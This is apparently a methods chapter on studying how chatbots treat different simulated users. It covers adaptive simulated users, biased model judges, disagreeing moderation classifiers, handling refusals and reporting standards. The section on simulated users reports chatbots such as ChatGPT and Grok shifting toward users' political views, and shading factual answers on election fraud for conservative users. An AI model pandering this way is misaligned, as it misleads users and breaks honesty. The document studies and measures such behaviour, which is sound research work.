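The direction of the changes is better evidence. After reading a text, the models consistently moved their stated views towards its politics. The conservative and progressive texts act as two branches of the conversation, and chance wouldn't move the answers in opposite directions. The reading evidently had some effect, although the percentages in the table overstate it by an unknown amount.

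### Simulated users who react

In the reading test, the researchers chose the text in advance. A simulated user who reacts to the chatbot makes the conversation more realistic but harder to interpret. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had a DeepSeek model play users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in three tones of voice. These users argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating their politics outright. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

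The simulated user's first message was similar every time the researchers repeated a condition, but later messages varied because they responded to the chatbot's replies. Suppose ChatGPT concedes a small point to a conservative user at turn 2, the user presses the point at turn 3, and ChatGPT concedes more at turn 4. The difference between its answers to conservative and liberal users at turn 4 then results partly from the difference at turn 2. Counting the two differences as separate signs of bias would exaggerate the evidence.

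The DeepSeek model playing the user could also have caused the movement by drifting towards the chatbot's view. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether the user kept to the assigned position in each conversation. Users did so in more than 85% of conversations in most conditions. Confrontational users almost never abandoned their position, yet the chatbots adapted to them the most. Drift by the simulated user is therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

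A more serious problem is the rule for ending a conversation. The simulated user stopped when it judged that it had convinced the chatbot, or that it never would. If, hypothetically, a chatbot had a 10% chance of sounding convinced at each turn regardless of what the user said, it would sound convinced at least once in 65% of ten-turn conversations. Because the user stops when the chatbot sounds convinced, measurements taken at the end will tend to show agreement. Stopping after a fixed number of turns avoids this.

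After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot the same six factual questions. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presential election, ChatGPT gave a plain "no" in about 60% to 70% of conversations with the most conservative users and in more than 85% of those with centrists and liberals. The other replies typically mentioned "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it told practically everyone "no".

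The identical wording makes these answers easier to compare than the conversations themselves, but they can't show whether ChatGPT was responding to the user's politics or sticking to concessions it had already made about elections. Asking the election question after a conversation about vaccines would help separate the two, because ChatGPT would have conceded less about elections by then.

### Fixed scripts or adaptive users

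With a fixed script, every chatbot gets the same user messages in the same order. Apart from chance, differences between two branches can come only from the change and the chatbot's own replies to it. But later messages may not fit those replies. A scripted "the second option sounds good" makes no sense if the chatbot offered only one option. Li and colleagues' replays have this limitation, since the users wrote their messages in response to replies that were no longer in the conversation.

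The two methods measure different effects, and the difference between their results is useful. Suppose an objection at turn 6 makes the chatbot's replies at turn 10 more flattering, by 30 points with an adaptive user and by 12 with a fixed script. Roughly 18 of the 30 points then come from the user's later reactions. The methods should agree on the reply at turn 6 itself, because the user hasn't yet had a chance to react, so the first reply after the change best isolates its direct effect.

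Some designs fall in between. Fresh and Shin discuss conversations in which each message comes from a short list written in advance. Laban and colleagues gave their simulated user fixed facts to reveal, and a model chose only the order and wording. They inspected several hundred of these conversations and found errors by the simulated user or the other automated parts in fewer than 5%. A user without such limits, as in the 20-turn audit of delusional conversations, can say much more that the researcher didn't plan.

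Simulated users can make an effect look too large or too small. Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as upper limits, because their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than most people do. Laban and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because real users misunderstand, give up or never supply all the facts. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate 488 exchanges for realism, and the clinicians called only 1% clearly artificial. But those ratings apply to single exchanges, and a simulated user can sound real in every message while being more persistent than a real patient would be. The simulated users in this study had instructions to look for harmful replies, so the results show what harmful replies a determined user can get, not how often ordinary users get them.

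## Scoring and reporting the answers

The way researchers score a study's answers can create a difference between personas or hide one. People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so many studies use a *model judge*, a second language model that grades them. If the judge is given information about who received an answer, its grade may reflect that person rather than the answer.

### Hiding the persona from the judge

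When Eloundou and colleagues were developing their test for harmful stereotypes, they at first told the judge which answer had gone to which group, and it labelled nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the group labels, it often still called the pair harmful, so it can't have been responding only to the answers. Rewording the instructions didn't help. They then hid the groups and had the judge identify which answer would stereotypically go to which group, which reduced the false alarms.

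A researcher can test any judge by showing it the same answer twice, labelled each time as a reply to a different persona. Any difference in scores beyond the noise floor must come from the label.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran a similar test on six older models. Each judge chose the better of two texts, and the researchers swapped the labels describing the writers. With short stories, Qwen3-235B chose the first story 74 percentage points more often when its writer was labelled educated and the other uneducated than when the labels were swapped. It mentioned education in only 13% of its explanations, so reading a judge's reasons is a poor way to check for bias. Gender labels changed the choices by at most 6 points, which may be chance with 100 pairs of texts. The labels described the writer of a text, not the user who asked for it, so the effects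 may differ in size in persona studies.

Blinding matters less when the judge only has to record a plain fact. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), the judge recorded which of two equally qualified candidates a reply favoured, and its instructions said which candidate belonged to a privileged group. The paper acknowledges that this could influence the judge, but recording the favoured candidate leaves less room for bias than rating helpfulness.

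Hiding the persona from the scorer fails when the answer reveals it, as in "Hi Tyrone" or "At 64, you should". Eloundou and colleagues filtered out the few prompts and answers that contained names or implied the user's gender or race. When the user's identity is stated in the prompt, such filtering could remove the effect under study, such as a patronising remark about the user's age. Replacing "Tyrone" with "[name]" discards less of the data.

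To check the blinding, the researcher can ask the judge to guess the persona behind each edited answer. If there are two equally common personas, about 50% correct guesses would suggest that the blinding worked. A rate of 80% would mean that the answers still contain clues, though these may be real differences in treatment, such as simpler words for one group. In that case, she should replace broad ratings with narrow questions, such as "Does the reply recommend seeing a doctor within two weeks?"

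### When the right score depends on the user

A judge can miss real harm if it isn't given details about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for advice on health and money without describing the user. A model judge then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a specific profile. The average was about 5 ("safe") for the generic user but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, such as someone with a low income, a chronic illness and little support.

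The researchers didn't formally check these ratings against human ones, and the judge may give lower scores whenever a profile sounds vulnerable. Testing profiles with problems irrelevant to the question would have shown how much of the two-point drop came from this effect.

Scoring in two steps avoids much of this conflict. First, a judge who doesn't know the persona records what the reply recommends. A program then compares that recommendation with the right one for that user, which an expert has written in advance. For the weight-loss question, the judge records only whether the reply recommends urgent investigation, and the answer key contains the age rule. This method works less well for tone or tact, which are hard to put in a key.

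The judge might not use the extra information it is given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing tendencies.

### Can a judge tell good personalisation from bad?

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested five model judges on 403 invented scenarios, each with a conversation history, a new request and two possible answers. One answer used the history suitably, and the other contained a planted error, such as ignoring a preference that still applied or following one that the user had since changed. Each judge received one answer at a time, with the full history, and classified its use of the history as suitable, too little or too much.

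Two people also judged the answers to 100 of the scenarios. The paper gives separate results for four of the five models.

| Judge | Errors caught | Suitable answers wrongly faulted |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of two) | 76.0% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 1.0% |

People were better than Kimi at catching answers that made too little use of the history (94.4% vs. 63.9%), but worse at catching those that made too much use of it (56.3% vs. 70.0%). Some of Kimi's advantage may come from its tendency to mark any answer as faulty.

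The model judges also confused the two kinds of error. On the full benchmark, they labelled 26.6% of the answers that neglected the history as using it too much. A study that relied on them could report that a chatbot stereotypes its users when it is ignoring their history. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped only slightly. Judges did much better when they saw both answers side by side, choosing the suitable one 89% of the time, but a real study rarely has a correct version of each answer. All five models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

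False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Let *s* be the share of errors a judge catches, *f* the share of good answers it wrongly faults, and *e* the true error rate. The judge will report

*m* = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

If a chatbot misuses the history in 10% of its answers, a judge with Kimi's rates would flag about 30% of the answers (0.1 × 68% + 0.9 × 26%). The two people would flag about 13%.

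Solving for *e* gives the corrected value, *e* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a sample of answers that people have also labelled. The confidence interval should account for sampling error in both the main test and the labelled sample.

The correction can mislead if the judge's error rates differ between the groups being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. For one judge, *s* − *f* was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Assuming the same error rates for both models could produce a confident result in the wrong direction.

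The same could happen with personas. If two personas both get 10% bad answers, but the judge wrongly faults 5% of one persona's good answers and 15% of the other's, the study will show a false 9-point gap. People should label a sample from every persona. Abeliuk and colleagues removed the names from answers before their judges rated them. They also had people rate 198 answers, but all of these came from one of their three models. They acknowledge that the judges may still have treated the profiles differently. Human labels need checking too, since even trained graders may agree only moderately, as they did in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

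### Three classifiers, three moderation rates

The choice of scorer can matter more than the factor under study. Lipphardt and colleagues ran three automatic classifiers on the same replies to detect *soft moderation*, meaning any moderation other than an outright refusal. One classifier was a small model they trained for the task. The table shows the share of replies each classifier flagged, on average and for WizardLM, a model without safety restrictions.

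| Classifier | Average | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| ChatGPT | 16.7% | 42.1% |
| Gemini | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The gap of about 38 points between classifiers is far larger than most differences between countries, such as Russia's 3 points above the average. Comparisons between models also depend on the classifier, because one isn't simply stricter than the other with every model. WizardLM was far below average according to the researchers' classifier and far above it according to ChatGPT.

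The classifications differ partly because moderation can be defined in different ways. When a user wrote that gay people are a burden to society, Gemini replied that it strongly disagreed and explained why. The researchers count this reply as soft moderation because the model didn't engage with the user on the user's terms. ChatGPT and Gemini classified the reply as unmoderated, and many readers would probably call it a direct answer.

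Two people checked more than 12,000 classifications and found that the researchers' classifier was right about soft moderation in 91% of cases. They presumably used the researchers' definition of soft moderation, so the result is little evidence that people with a different definition would agree with the classifier.

The classifier may also have partly learned to recognise sensitive topics, because its training data included replies to 102 sensitive statements from the study's own collection and to 102 harmless ones, such as a remark about sunny weather. It must have learned more than that, because it flagged few of WizardLM's replies on the same topics. Testing it on plain, complete answers to sensitive questions would show how often it wrongly flags an answer as moderated because of its topic.

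### Refusals and missing answers

Leaving out refusals can hide a large difference between personas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two personas ask the same 100 questions.

| | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 81 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 14 | 10 |
| No answer | 5 | 30 |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 85% | 86% |
| Accuracy among all questions | 81% | 60% |

A researcher who drops the unanswered questions finds no difference in accuracy, although persona B receives 21 fewer right answers. Persona B also receives fewer wrong answers, which could matter more if the questions are about drug doses. The researcher should report the counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, so that readers can decide how bad a refusal is.

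Accuracy among answered questions isn't even a fair comparison of the answers, because the chatbot answered different questions for the two personas. Suppose persona A got answers to all 70 questions that the chatbot answered for persona B, and 67 of those answers were right. On these questions, the chatbot's accuracy is 96% for persona A and 86% for persona B. The overall rates look equal only because the chatbot also answered 25 harder questions for persona A and got 14 right.

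Technical failures need different treatment from refusals. A researcher can resend a question if the connection drops, but if she keeps resending refused questions until the chatbot answers, she erases any difference in how often it refuses different users.

A study should also report when there were no refusals. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* reports none in 100 answers, 20 from each of five models. But a model that refuses 10% of such questions would still answer all 20 about 12% of the time, so the result for each model is only weak evidence that it rarely refuses.

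### One-word answers and length

Forcing a chatbot to answer "Yes" or "No" makes scoring easy, but it can hide differences between the answers users get. "Yes, book an appointment today" and "Yes, if it goes on for another month" both become "Yes". It can also exaggerate differences, because a chatbot that would normally tell everyone "it depends" has to pick one answer, and a slight influence from the user's name may then turn a "Yes" into a "No".

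Abeliuk and colleagues used open-ended requests instead. A judge rated GPT-4o mini's employment advice about a quarter of a standard deviation more helpful for users with high-status names. A yes-or-no question might well have missed this difference. A sensible compromise is to collect full answers, code them afterwards, and repeat some questions in the forced format to see whether the gap is similar.

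Answer length can distort scores too. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier work on *verbosity bias*, the tendency of model judges to score longer answers higher regardless of quality. If one persona gets longer answers, a model judge may score them higher even if the advice is the same.

Adjusting the scores for length can hide worse treatment, because a shorter answer may itself be the worse treatment. In Lipphardt and colleagues' data, the median moderated reply had 398 characters and the median unmoderated one had 906. The researcher should check each answer for specific content and report length separately. She also has to decide whether to count per answer or per word, because an answer with three warnings in 300 words contains more warnings than one with two in 100 words, but half as many per word.

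### Choosing measures in advance

A researcher who can choose between several judges, prompts and measures after seeing the results can find almost any effect. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to redo 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the new labels. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, usually by missing a real effect. Among the hypotheses with no real effect, a researcher could have found a significant one for 94.4% by choosing among the models and a few prompt wordings.

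Correcting for multiple comparisons requires knowing how many measures the researcher tried. She should develop the scoring on pilot answers, then write down the measures, the judge's instructions and how she will treat refusals before scoring the main study. If she notices something unexpected later, she can report it as exploratory. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers report every combination of model and prompt they tried.

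### Relative and absolute differences

Lipphardt and colleagues found soft moderation in 26.8% of replies from DeepSeek's online version and 23.2% from the version they ran on their own servers. The *absolute* difference is 3.6 percentage points, or 36 more moderated replies per 1,000. The *relative* difference is about 15%, because 3.6 is about 15% of 23.2.

A reader who sees only "15% higher" could mistake it for a rise from 23% to 38%. The relative change also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. The share of replies *without* soft moderation is 76.8% offline and 73.2% online, so the same 3.6-point difference is a relative fall of only 5%.

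In their abstract, the researchers mistakenly attribute the higher rate to the version on their own servers. The abstract gives only the relative difference, so its readers can't notice the mistake. Stating both rates would have prevented this and taken little more space.

### What a report must state

*Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), known as CHART, is a useful starting point. Its 12 items and 39 subitems cover details such as the model, the prompts, how the researchers sent their queries and the sample size. A study of context also has to describe the user it simulated. The table shows what an invented study of names and health advice might report.

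| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | GPT-6, as named in the app, 1–4 December 2026 |
| Access route and tier | ChatGPT's website, Plus accounts |
| Settings | Web search off, custom instructions empty, temperature unknown |
| Full context text | Every memory line and placebo, word for word; the company's system prompt is unknown |
| Location method | Home connections in Leeds, no VPN |
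| History | New accounts with one saved memory each; personalised temporary chats |
| Repeats | 200 questions, five answers per condition, random order |
| Exclusions | 12 connection failures, sent again; 31 refusals, kept and counted |
| Raw answers | All answers, with the judge's model, instructions and scores |
| Where the claim applies | Health questions in English from Plus users in England with a name in memory |

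If a researcher can't find out a setting, she should report it as "unknown" instead of leaving it out. Publishing the raw answers lets others rescore them with a different definition, which is especially valuable for something as disputed as moderation. Answers from real users' accounts may contain private details, so she should remove those before publishing and say that she did.

A study's claims should cover only the contexts it tested. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, reports its access routes, query dates and location. It compares the chatbots as products in the configurations it recorded and doesn't attribute the results to the underlying models alone.
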